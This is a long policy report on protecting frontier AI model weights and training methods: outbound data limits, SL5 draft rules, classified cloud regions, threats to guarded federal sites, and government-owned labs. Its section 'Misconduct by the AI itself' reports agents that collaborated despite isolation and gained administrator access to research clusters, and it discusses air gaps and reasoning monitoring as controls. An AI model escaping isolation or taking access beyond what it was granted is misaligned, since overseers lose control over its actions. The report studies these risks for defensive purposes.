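| The full model | 2,000 GB | 20 years |
| A 4-bit copy | 500 GB | 5 years |
| A copy ten times smaller, as RAND advised assuming | 200 GB | 2 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 125 GB | 15 months |

A thief could match these times only by using the whole connection continuously without being noticed, so a real theft would probably take longer. Still, the 5% limit looks loose for a model that a state wants to keep secret for years. To make the fastest theft in the table take ten years, the operator would need to cut the limit to 12.5 gigabytes a year, or about 0.6% of the model's size.

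How much a limit on outgoing data would hamper legitimate users depends on what the model is for. At roughly four bytes per token, 100 gigabytes a year is about 25 billion tokens. A chatbot with a billion users could give each of them 25 tokens a year, about one sentence. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, which some called very useful and others called ineffective and harmful to normal work. For a public chatbot, the critics are clearly right about the harm. A research cluster could probably work within the limit, since it can process most results inside the enclave and send out summaries. The SL5 draft also suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

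The bandwidth limit does much less to protect know-how. A one-megabyte document explaining a new training method would get out in just over five minutes at 25 kilobits per second.

### Why the rules strain at gigawatt scale

**Buildings and links.** Each of the 17 buildings planned at Portsmouth would need a SCIF-like shell. The SL5 draft requires every weight enclave to stay within "a single physical facility". Several buildings on one campus might count as a single facility, since the draft describes hardened, alarmed conduits for enclave traffic between buildings, but this is unclear. If they don't count, the largest training runs would have to fit in one building.

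The rule for separate sites is much clearer. No network may directly connect two enclaves, and any transfer above the data limit has to travel on encrypted drives, much as OpenAI's staff carried a model to Los Alamos in briefcases. Companies are moving in the opposite direction. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links distant data centers with dedicated fiber so that they can train a model together. The task force speculates that sites could exchange updates by drive once a day, but it says that training across several sites may be infeasible under its rules. A developer that followed the draft would therefore want one very large site, which is the hardest kind to find power for.

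**Cooling and power.** A data center with a gigawatt of computing equipment could hold up to 10,000 racks, each drawing more than 100 kilowatts. If they all processed protected weights, each would need a shielded enclosure with openings for coolant pipes and power cables. More pipes would pass through the building's outer shell to reach the chillers. The data center would also need equipment that can smooth out hundreds of megawatts of power. A classified meeting room has only a handful of openings and doesn't need such equipment. The task force has not settled whether weaker shielding would be enough for the racks, or how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several secure areas share.

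**Repair crews.** Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails every day and sometimes every hour, and that one failure can halt a training run lasting several weeks. The SL5 draft requires a continuous escort for every technician without top-tier clearance. Keeping two top-tier employees in a building around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time jobs. Seventeen buildings would need about 143 such employees, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave or escorts for repair crews.

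This tier in the draft is meant for the people entrusted with the weights, a group many security experts want to keep small. Even at SL3, RAND would let at most 50 people work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Some of its experts wanted the total with access to be in the low tens. A technician who can touch a server can't necessarily access the weights on it, especially if the chip keeps them encrypted. But until chips can withstand physical attacks, an operator would have to either clear many more people or wait longer for repairs.

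**Foreign-made equipment.** For SL5, RAND wanted hardware that a company had developed itself or bought from an "extremely reliable source". Developing most of a data center's hardware in-house is unrealistic because the parts come from all over the world. Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply chain for AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured, partly because intense demand has shortened the time between new products. Buyers also have little leverage because few companies make the main components. At 72 chips per rack, 10,000 racks would hold 720,000 chips, so inspectors could examine only a small share closely. Even a much narrower rule can be disruptive, judging by the Army's warning about the House's proposed ban on certain foreign-made parts.

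**Cost and delay.** The SL5 draft does not estimate what its measures would cost. RAND's 2024 study gives a staffing benchmark for SL3 of at least two dozen security staff or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. A developer with 5,000 employees would need 250, and RAND expected SL4 to require greater capacity. These numbers come from expert interviews, not from experience running a secured gigawatt campus. RAND said only that some SL5 measures might take years. The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 suggests two to three years of preparation after its draft.

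A smaller data center that only runs finished models would avoid many of these problems. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes such facilities at SL5 and concludes that they can be built today with proven technology. Two years earlier, RAND had considered SL5 impossible. The proposed sites would use links that physically carry data in only one direction, along with fixed software and tight restrictions on who can enter. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the restrictions make them unsuitable for many other uses. Frontier training would be a particularly poor fit because researchers constantly change their code and technicians constantly replace broken parts.

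## How do intelligence agencies already use commercial clouds for secret work?

US intelligence agencies have kept top-secret data in a cloud run by Amazon since 2014, and the Pentagon now buys similar services from four companies. Each company sets up a separate copy of its commercial cloud in a group of data centers, called a region, which staff with security clearances run on isolated networks. Secret regions are probably the best precedent for private companies running compute under a state's security rules, but they are a better guide to using finished AI models than to training new ones.

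### The CIA's contract with Amazon

In June 2012 the CIA invited bids for a cloud that all the intelligence agencies could share. It wanted an established cloud company to build a "custom clone" of its public cloud (Wheeler, 2013, *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States*). The company would install and operate this copy on government premises, according to *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints about federal contracts.

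The CIA chose Amazon as its cloud provider in February 2013. The widely reported $600 million was the most the agency could order during the first few years, not a fixed price. For a set of sample orders, the CIA put Amazon's price at $148 million and IBM's at $94 million. It judged Amazon's technology good enough to be worth the difference.

IBM protested, and in June GAO upheld two of its complaints. For one of the sample orders, the CIA had not compared the two companies' prices on the same basis. It had also let Amazon narrow a promise to keep viruses out so that it covered only software Amazon itself had developed and supplied. IBM also complained that the CIA had ignored news reports of outages in Amazon's public cloud. GAO rejected this complaint, finding that the evaluators knew about the reports and that the reports didn't show whether Amazon had broken its service commitments.

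The CIA agreed to reopen the bidding, and Amazon sued to stop it. In October 2013, Judge Wheeler ruled for Amazon. He found that IBM had never had a chance of winning and seemed to have manufactured its pricing complaint, which IBM denied. IBM withdrew from the dispute that month (Russell-Kraft, 2013, *IBM Backs Out Of $600M CIA Cloud Contract Row With Amazon*).

The argument about viruses is also relevant to AI, because a secure data center runs software from many suppliers and someone has to vouch for it. Wheeler accepted the CIA's view that the promise was redundant, but a government hosting frontier models would probably want a clearer answer about who vouches for the software.

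### From one vendor to several

The CIA spread its next contract across several companies. Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020) reported that Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle would compete for orders over 15 years, worth "tens of billions" of dollars in total. The CIA would not name the winners, but Microsoft and Google confirmed they were among them, according to Bloomberg Government's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal*. At the time, Amazon was the only cloud infrastructure company approved at every classification level the work required, so the CIA could not yet use all five companies for its most secret work.

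The Pentagon abandoned an earlier cloud contract after a long legal battle and accusations of political interference. In December 2022 it split a new one, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a ceiling of $9 billion (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*). By mid-2025 the four companies had received more than $3 billion in orders, according to DefenseScoop.

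The contract can run until November 2027. The Pentagon had planned to invite bids for a successor in early 2026 but was still circulating a draft in May, according to GovernmentContracts' *JWCC Draft Performance Work Statement (PWS)* (2026).

### Inside a secret region

The *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), the rulebook of the Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), covers clouds for data up to Secret. All of a Secret cloud's infrastructure must be separate from the company's other systems, and the company can offer it only under contract to a federal agency. Customers connect through private links to the military's Secret network or through other approved circuits. DISA still expects a Secret cloud to be an exact or close copy of the commercial one.

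The hardware can be on government or private premises. The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement*, which sets out what the four companies must deliver, allows classified and unclassified data centers to share a location if the classified one meets the clearance rules. A frontier developer could perhaps similarly put one highly secured building on an ordinary commercial campus.

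Staff who support classified cloud services must generally be US citizens. Those who support Secret-level services need a background investigation every ten years, and those who support Top Secret-level services need a more thorough one every six. The cloud company also needs a Top Secret facility clearance.

Before a commercial cloud can hold the Pentagon's data, an independent assessor examines it and DISA decides whether it is secure enough. The official responsible for each system that will run there must then accept the remaining risk. Amazon's top-secret cloud follows a separate directive for intelligence systems, ICD 503, according to AWS's *Top Secret Cloud*.

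Cloud companies develop most of their software on the commercial side and carry it into the secret region through a cross-domain solution, a guarded gateway between networks with different classifications. The Department of Defense requires this gateway to carry the company's security updates from less secret networks to more secret ones. Agencies can move their own data in both directions. Some government account holders can let through a file that the automatic checks flagged as malicious, if they accept the risk.

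Companies must submit each new commercial service for approval at every classification level within 30 days, unless they get an exception. This keeps the secret copy up to date, but if a spy hid malicious code in a commercial update and the checks missed it, the company itself would carry the code into the secret region.

### Who can see the data, and who can switch the service off?

The Department of Defense requires companies to give it sole control of the encryption keys for its data, so it can make stored data unreadable by destroying the key. This protects files on a disk well, but computers usually have to decrypt data to work on it. An operator's technicians might therefore find a way to see data in use, which is one reason they need clearances.

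The government can inspect the companies' facilities, records and systems. Testers certified by the National Security Agency can also attack a company's cloud when and where the Pentagon chooses. They may act as an outside hacker, an insider, or someone who can touch the hardware but has no access to the data. The Pentagon has good reasons to keep the results secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how well the regions withstand attacks. The agencies' repeated contracts suggest that they are satisfied, although switching systems would also be expensive.

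The government can turn individual services on or off for its own users. It can also order a company to fix a critical security problem within eight hours.

But the company still runs the machines, as the Pentagon requires. A company that loses control of its infrastructure can lose the contract. Shutting down the service would breach the company's obligation to keep it running around the clock, but the contract doesn't make a shutdown physically impossible. If the company rents its infrastructure, the owner must give the government 120 days' notice before ending the arrangement. DISA also wants six months' notice before a cloud company changes hands, so agencies have time to retrieve their data.

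The government therefore relies mainly on contracts, advance notice and alternative vendors. Trump's June 2026 memorandum is stricter about AI, since it tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also involves a developer's power over its own models.

A frontier developer would need further protection, because the Pentagon's exclusive keys are for the Pentagon's data and the weights of a commercial model belong to its developer. Before placing a model in someone else's secret region, the developer would want to agree on who can decrypt the weights.

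### Nuclear secrets and frontier models

The newest example is a cloud for Secret and Restricted Data, set up with Amazon, that NNSA (2026) announced on June 30, 2026. Restricted Data is the legal category that covers the design of nuclear weapons. The cloud is the first authorized to process this kind of data across the whole agency, and it will link the agency's laboratories, plants and other sites. Staff will use it for engineering, simulation and data analysis, and for the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI.

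This is strong evidence that the US government will trust a private company to run a cloud for its most dangerous secrets. It is weaker evidence about frontier computing, because NNSA did not say how large the cloud is or whether anyone will train models there.

Amazon's plans are closer to the scale of frontier AI. In November 2025, it announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the government, according to SiliconANGLE. The investment would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, more than New Carlisle has today, with construction starting in 2026. Amazon plans to spread this capacity over its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, but it did not say how much each would get. GovCloud is for unclassified work, so the classified share could be small.

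The investment is also relevant to whether a company would finance a Top Secret campus on an Army base. Amazon says it already serves more than 11,000 government agencies, so it can expect to fill new data centers without a commitment from any one customer. A developer with a single building on a base would take a much bigger risk.

Agencies can already use AI models in these regions. AWS says Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several developers, is available in its top-secret cloud. Amazon said its investment would give agencies more access to models including Anthropic's Claude, and that customers in its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions would get the new capabilities. Los Alamos also has a frontier model, OpenAI's o3, on a classified network, but the government owns the computer there.

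Smaller AI companies may not need to build their own secure offices to work in the top-secret cloud. A company called Westway offers Amazon's partners accredited rooms already connected to that cloud. A frontier developer could use similar rooms to support a model for the government without converting its own headquarters.

### How much of this applies to frontier training?

The two-step accreditation would carry over most easily to AI data centers. A government could approve a secured building and its operator once, then judge each developer's project separately. Independent assessors could do much of the checking, as they do for clouds, but they would need standards, and those for AI data centers are still unfinished.

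Using cleared staff would solve only part of the problem. The people who operate a secret cloud region need clearances, but most of the engineers who write the cloud company's software can stay on the commercial side and send their work in. Frontier researchers, however, need to experiment with the model itself. If they all needed clearances, a developer that depends on foreign researchers would have to exclude some of its best people.

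Competition is valuable too, but it would be harder to arrange. The Department of Defense requires each cloud company to plan how the government could move its data elsewhere, up to 100 exabytes in one scenario. A two-terabyte model is 50 million times smaller, so a developer could move its weights easily, but it might not find another secured site with enough chips and electricity to continue training.

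Secret cloud regions differ from frontier training mainly in what needs protecting. A secret region protects the customer's data, and its software is much the same product that the cloud company sells to everyone else. In frontier training, the developer needs to protect the model, which is also its product. A company that trained a model in a secret region would have to move the weights out before it could serve the public, because the region's customers are government agencies and their contractors.

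The existing regions are also a poor guide to the scale of frontier training. Four companies shared $3 billion in orders under the Pentagon's contract over about two and a half years, roughly a tenth of the estimated cost of OpenAI's Abilene campus. The contract already requires tools for training AI models on classified data, but agencies can adapt a model to their own data with far less compute than it takes to develop a frontier model.

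Even a region with enough chips in total might have them spread across too many sites. The Pentagon requires each company to have at least three data centers at every classification level, with two of them at least 400 miles apart and on separate power grids. This helps the service survive a disaster, but a developer following the SL5 draft would want a single large site.

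## What does a guarded government site protect against, and what does it leave exposed?

When the Department of Energy first asked companies about building on its land in April 2025, it listed "secure locations" among the advantages. An open parcel like the one outside the Oak Ridge laboratory's fence offers little of that security. A site such as Savannah River has guards and badge checks, which help most against people trying to get in and much less against hackers, dishonest employees and thefts that happen off site.

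In its 2026 study of how to protect AI training methods, RAND lists 44 ways to steal them, most of which also work for model weights. Only nine involve unauthorized physical access, and one of those is gaining access to devices kept off-site, such as a laptop in an employee's home. This suggests that guarding a site addresses a small part of the problem, though the count doesn't show how often attackers use each type of attack.

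### Armed attack and sabotage

Guards are most clearly useful against an armed group on the ground. RAND considers an armed break-in far riskier and more resource-intensive for the attacker than sneaking in, and a government guard force further increases the resources needed. On an open parcel, the tenant's own guards would have to hold out until the police arrived.

Guards and fences can do little about an attack from the air. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) described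 how the outages affected banking and payments. Gathering computing at a few large sites could make them more tempting targets.

An attacker could also launch a drone from just outside an American site. The Energy Department has legal power to stop threatening drones, but as of January 2024, the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain nuclear facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* limited this power to facilities that the Energy Secretary has identified and that store or use special nuclear material, which is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. A tenant's data center wouldn't qualify just by being near such a facility. The Defense Department has a similar power under the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, which also applies only to "covered" facilities. A company building on a base should ask whether its data center would count.

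Saboteurs could stop a training run without reaching the chips, by cutting the power lines that run for miles beyond the campus fence. Only the developer can make sure that an attack doesn't destroy the model, by keeping recent checkpoints at a second site. Those checkpoints then need protection too.

The attacker could even be the host country's own army. RAND points out that during the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent armed soldiers into data centers across the country. This seems very unlikely in the United States, but a developer choosing a host abroad should consider who commands the guards.

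### Intruders and nearby spies

Many intruders rely on deception rather than force. In one of RAND's examples, attackers posed as janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank and installed keyloggers, which record what people type. A government checkpoint makes this harder because an impostor has to fool the site's guards and then the tenant's own security, which is the only protection on an open parcel.

Guards rely on cameras and electronic locks, and a spy who controls these may get past a guard who is doing everything right. In March 2021, the security camera company Verkada reported that attackers had gained access to some of its customers' video. People with access to a site can also carry equipment out. In 2024, a civilian contractor for the U.S. Navy was indicted for removing and reselling computer equipment, including hard drives.

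Distance makes it much harder for spies to collect sounds or radio signals. RAND mentions a handheld directional microphone that works at up to 150 meters. It could not reach a building with a kilometer of guarded land on every side, but a state highway runs through the Oak Ridge parcel. The faint signals that computers leak could not realistically carry a whole model's weights, which are too large. They might carry a password or an encryption key, which could be enough to get the weights another way.

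Shielding the building reduces these leaks further, but RAND's experts disagreed about whether it is worth the money. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that it is, while most from the intelligence world thought shielding was essential against a state attacker. Distance is cheaper for a developer on a large federal site, since the empty land is already there.

Distance and guards do not protect a site against a device that is already inside. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the U.S. embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device hidden in it, which the Americans did not discover until 1952.

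### Remote hacking

A fence doesn't stop hackers who attack over the internet, so a data center on a guarded site is no safer from them than one on an unguarded site with the same internet connection and software.

An air gap helps much more but isn't perfect. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware, found over 15 years, that used USB devices to reach isolated networks. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant, allegedly got in when a mechanic plugged in a USB device. Guards and air gaps work best together because an air gap forces the attacker to get something physically into the building, where the guards have a chance to catch it.

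The Energy Department has had trouble keeping hackers out of its networks. In July 2025, hackers breached the NNSA, its nuclear weapons agency, through a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. A department spokesman said the attacks began affecting the department on July 18, according to Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025). In Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025), a person familiar with the matter said that other parts of the department were also hit, but that the NNSA was not known to have lost any sensitive or classified information.

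Microsoft said three Chinese groups had been exploiting SharePoint since at least July 7 (Salem, 2025, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*). The attacks affected hundreds of organizations, so the hackers may not have singled out the nuclear agency. According to Quartz, the attacks hit only organizations that ran SharePoint on their own servers, not customers of Microsoft's cloud version. In this case, at least, the government would have been safer letting Microsoft host the software.

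The breach is evidence that government ownership does not keep hackers out. It also supports the case for isolation, since the known damage did not extend to classified data. A tenant might overlook the risk to its own documents that the breach points to. The host government is likely to hold the tenant's security plan, floor plans and lists of staff with badges, all very useful to a spy, and it may keep them on ordinary office systems.

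The rest is up to the developer. It has to fix software flaws quickly, limit which programs can read the weights, and cap how much data can leave.

### Bribed or coerced staff

The experts at RAND's 2025 workshop consistently ranked human spying as the top threat. A foreign intelligence service can offer money, threaten someone's family or start a romance. It can also train its own agent to be a strong job candidate and wait for the company to hire that person. RAND's examples include sailors who took bribes to send information to China.

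An open parcel does not protect against insiders, and a guarded site helps only if the host vets the people who work in the data center. Savannah River would not require clearances for a tenant's staff. Government vetting would probably catch more than a company's own checks.

Some people pass the checks and still steal secrets. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA employee, took many of the agency's secret hacking tools from an isolated network. The CIA didn't realize this until WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017. An internal review that October could only estimate the size of the theft at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, because the agency had not monitored what users did on that network. The review also found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives.

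The theft of data from the CIA is probably the closest precedent for the theft of a model from a government facility. The low estimate of the stolen data, 180 gigabytes, is more than the 125 gigabytes a thief might need for a useful part of a trillion-weight model. The high estimate is 17 times the size of the full two-terabyte model. The CIA had guards, clearances and an isolated network, but it lacked some basic precautions that any careful company could take.

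Carelessness can also expose secrets. In September 2025, the Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* announced an inquiry into whether classified information was processed on unapproved computers at a nuclear security laboratory in Santa Barbara, California. The case concerns the kind of contractor that might run a secured data center, though the notice is not a finding of guilt.

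A government host also brings in more people, such as guards, inspectors and maintenance contractors, and a spy could recruit any of them. The developer can limit the damage by letting very few people near the weights, requiring two of them to act together, and disabling drives that nobody needs.

### Tampered equipment

RAND's experts thought tampering with hardware would be hard for weaker attackers, because it takes physical access or a relationship with the manufacturer. Slipping malicious code into software that AI developers use is much easier, and the experts rated it feasible for almost all attackers.

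A guarded site can protect equipment after it arrives. Guards can watch deliveries and lock up spare parts so that nobody swaps in an altered one, but guarding a chip does not fix a hidden flaw it had when it left the factory. At Oak Ridge, the possible lease clause on foreign equipment would give the government notice of some risky purchases, and it could apply whether or not the site is guarded.

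A government might know from its intelligence work which suppliers to avoid, and it can share that with a developer whether or not the developer uses a government site. The developer still has to choose the chips, test samples and check the outside code it uses. For the most sensitive work, RAND suggests buying equipment for separate projects through separate channels, so that one bad supplier can't compromise all of them.

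### Offices, homes and partner clouds

Guarding a training site does almost nothing to prevent theft elsewhere. RAND describes burglaries of employees' homes, spies who open laptops left in hotel rooms, and inspections of devices at airports. In a 2025 indictment, U.S. prosecutors accused an employee of a major technology firm of uploading its technical secrets and leaving to start another company. Researchers also reveal sensitive information by accident, for example when a friendly stranger at a conference asks about their work.

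A developer could move its researchers to the guarded site. RAND's proposed measures for its highest security level include a ban on remote work on the most sensitive methods, travel restrictions and on-site housing. Los Alamos worked somewhat like this during the Second World War, but many AI researchers would probably change employers rather than accept these conditions.

Securing the developer's own training site doesn't protect the copies of its models stored in partner clouds, because the developer doesn't run those buildings. It can demand strong security in its contracts and refuse to send its best models to partners with weak security.

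### Misconduct by the AI itself

The threat may also come from the model, and a perimeter does not restrain what runs inside it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation collaborated in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents also gained administrator access to a cluster of the company's own research computers.

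An air gap around the whole facility could keep an AI system from attacking other companies, but the system might still take over machines on the same network. The host could make the outer boundary more reliable by running the only gateway itself, on equipment that neither the developer nor its AI can change. This would be an advantage over a private site, though a developer could also hire another company to run the gateway.

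Inside the boundary, the developer has to provide the protection. OpenAI responded with more isolated test environments, less internet access, tighter control of model weights and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. It also set stricter requirements for alignment, which means getting models to act as their developers intend. These requirements may matter most in the long run. Researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

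### Following one model's weights

Suppose a company trains a model in an air-gapped data center on a guarded federal site. It tests the model for a few months, lets its staff use it, and then releases it to the public through 20 inference data centers, some of which belong to partner clouds.

| Step | Where the weights are | Does the guarded training site help? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | On the site's chips and in checkpoints stored there | Yes |
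| Testing | On the site, unless a team copies the model to another cluster | Yes, if the testers work on the site |
| Staff use | On the site if staff work there; otherwise on a cluster they can reach from their offices | Only if staff come to the site |
| Shipping | On encrypted drives or in transit over a network | Only until the weights leave the site |
| Public release | At 20 other data centers | No |
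| After release | At those 20 sites, with old checkpoints still at the training site | Only for the old checkpoints |

The company loses much of the site's protection before it releases the model publicly. If hundreds of employees want to use the model from their desks, someone has to connect it to the office network or copy it to a less isolated cluster. Testing is easier to keep on the site, because most testers only need to send the model questions and read its answers. RAND pointed out in 2024 that few uses of a model require people to read the weights freely.

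Copies of model weights on researchers' laptops are an avoidable gap, and a company that allows them undermines the protection it pays for at a guarded site. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* expected companies to increasingly keep weights only in data centers.

When the model is released, its weights go from one isolated site to the 20 inference data centers, which need connections to customers. According to SecurityWeek's summary, a 2024 RAND study concluded that models that have to interact with the internet probably could not be secured with the methods of the time.

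### Is it worth guarding one site?

The main argument against spending heavily on a guarded training site is that a thief needs only one copy of the weights and will look for the place with the weakest security. RAND notes that securing particular copies has no value once a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company serves a model from 20 inference sites without publishing its weights, and that each of those sites and the guarded training site has an independent 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year. The chance of a loss from at least one of the 21 sites is 1 − 0.98^21, or about 35%. Making the training site perfectly secure would lower that only to 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. The real risks would not be independent, because one software flaw could affect many of the inference sites at once, but securing the training site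 would still make little difference.

The usual reply is that the newest unreleased models matter most. Before release, the training site may hold the only copy, in which case securing the site would remove nearly all the risk of theft from a data center. Some models are also never released. In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it didn't intend to release.

Stolen weights lose value over time. According to RAND, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a rival that kept up with the latest methods could match today's model two years from now with about an eighth of the compute. A thief therefore gains most by stealing a model early, which is when a guarded training site helps most. The site helps less if the company releases the model a few weeks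 after finishing it.

Training methods also need protecting. RAND says some methods may be worth more to a thief than any single model, because a better way of training can improve every later model. A thief needs plenty of compute and skilled engineers to use stolen methods, so the concern is mainly theft by states and rival companies.

A guarded data center protects training methods poorly. It can keep the training code and logs on isolated machines, but the researchers know how the training works and will take that knowledge with them when they leave. The case for a guarded site is therefore convincing for unreleased weights but much weaker for methods, unless the developer also accepts strict rules about where its researchers work and whom they talk to. A developer that wants to protect its newest models should probably secure its training site, but it should secure its internal clusters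 and offices at the same time.

### Threats and arrangements

The high-security building in this table is one with shielding, an air gap and vetted staff who never work alone.

| Threat | Leased open parcel | Guarded site, ordinary data center | Guarded site, high-security building | What only the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed attack and sabotage | Only the tenant's own guards | Good against people on the ground, poor against drones | Much the same | Keep checkpoints at a second site |
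| Physical intrusion | Only the tenant's own checks | Strong | Very strong | Control who can touch the servers |
| Nearby signal collection | Little protection | Distance helps | Strong | Keep keys and sensitive conversations away from exposed rooms |
| Remote hacking | No added protection | No added protection | Strong while the air gap holds | Fix flaws quickly, restrict access to weights and limit outgoing data |
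| Bribed or coerced staff | No added protection | Little, unless the host vets the data center's staff | Better, but insiders can still steal | Give very few people access and require two to act together |
| Tampered hardware | At most, the government gets notice of some risky equipment | Protects equipment after delivery | Also includes closer inspection | Choose suppliers and chips carefully, and check outside code |
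| Theft from offices and partner clouds | No added protection | No added protection | None, unless researchers and models stay on the site | Protect offices and devices, and choose partners carefully |
| Misconduct by the AI | No added protection | No added protection | The air gap limits how far it can spread | Train, isolate and monitor the models |

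## Could frontier models be trained in government-owned, contractor-operated facilities?

Contractors already run supercomputers for the Department of Energy, and the largest one the department has announced could train a model with more compute than any known model had used by mid-2025. But the department's laboratories have far less computing power than the leading AI companies. If a laboratory trained a frontier model under its standard contract, the government would probably own the weights.

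### How a GOCO laboratory works

The federal government owns Los Alamos, but a company called Triad National Security manages it for the NNSA, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026). Triad's members are the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle, a nonprofit research organization. The scientists work for Triad and are not civil servants. If the NNSA hires a new operator, most of them stay and work for that operator instead.

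Ordinary companies can run government-owned laboratories. AT&T ran Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory in Albuquerque, from 1949 to 1993 without taking a fee, and a Honeywell subsidiary runs it now. A frontier developer could in principle run a government-owned AI laboratory.

Triad runs Los Alamos under a management and operating contract. The government reimburses Triad's allowable costs, so it doesn't have to raise money for a supercomputer. The government also pays Triad a fee, which is small compared with the laboratory's budget and depends partly on an annual performance review. NNSA staff in a field office at Los Alamos oversee the work. The federal contracting officer can order Triad to suspend work, and the government can end the contract at its own convenience.

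Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government covers the operator's liability to the public for a nuclear accident. The government also normally reimburses other claims that insurance doesn't cover, unless the operator's managers acted in bad faith. These terms weren't written with AI in mind, so an operator training frontier models would probably want explicit protection against claims over harm the models cause, since those claims could far exceed its fee.

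Except in sensitive fields such as weapons, a nonprofit operator can usually take ownership of its employees' inventions, while the government keeps a free license to use them. But the government generally owns the data and software that the operator first produces under the contract, though the operator can ask permission to copyright software and license it to others.

### What the laboratories' supercomputers can do

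Los Alamos is buying two supercomputers, Mission and Vision, which HPE will build with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) plans to use Mission only for classified work and Vision for unclassified research. It expected both to be operating in 2027, but NNSA (2026) now expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028.

NVIDIA announced that Mission will include 2,300 standalone CPUs, or general-purpose processors, but gave no total for the GPUs, which do most of the computation in AI training. Mission's first part, Starlight, is very small by frontier standards, with two racks that would hold 144 GPUs at the usual 72 per rack.

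The Department of Energy's larger AI machines are at other laboratories. In October 2025 it announced two systems for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago (*Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, 2025). Equinox would have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Solstice would have 100,000. The department described the deal as "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry" but didn't explain who would own the chips, so Solstice may be only partly government-owned.

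Oak Ridge has a similar partnership with AMD. The partnership's first machine, Lux, was running by November 2026 (Amir, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, 2026). The contractor UT-Battelle manages the laboratory (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers*, 2025). AMD is sharing the cost of Lux, and the laboratory operates it for the department. A larger system, Discovery, is due in 2028. AMD puts the total for both machines at $1 billion of private and public money.

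These announcements don't give power figures, but chip counts allow a rough estimate. At 100 kilowatts or more per rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs, Solstice would need at least 140 megawatts. The same ratio gives a maximum number of chips for OpenAI's Abilene campus.

| System | AI chips | Power for computing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission and Vision, Los Alamos | GPU total not announced | Not announced | Full deployment in 2027 and 2028 |
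| Lux, Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 GPUs | Probably under 10 MW | Running |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 GPUs | At least 14 MW | Due in 2026 |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 GPUs | At least 140 MW | No date announced |
| Abilene (private) | Up to about 590,000 GPUs | 824 MW | Running |
| New Carlisle (private) | Not comparable, because Amazon uses its own chips | 1,037 MW | Running |

Lux has just enough capacity to train a large model. Oak Ridge National Laboratory allocates 3.5 million node-hours a year on it, split evenly between the government's Genesis Mission and paying users. A node is a server with eight GPUs. At 40% of its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, it performs about 5.8 × 10^19 calculations an hour. A training run of 10^26 calculations, roughly what a recent frontier model took by Ostrovsky's figure, would need 1.74 million node-hours. That is almost exactly the paying users' share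 for a year, and AMD needs some of that share for its own development and testing.

Solstice would be much more useful. If its chips are about as fast as those in Lux, it could perform 1.7 × 10^27 calculations in 100 days. That is about four times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 3, which was the largest known training run when *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) was written. But a developer would also need compute for its experiments, and the department has promised Solstice to scientists across the country. A frontier developer with only Solstice would probably fall behind its competitors.

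### What the Genesis Mission offers

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025 (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025). He compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up science. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes the goal as doubling scientific productivity within a decade.

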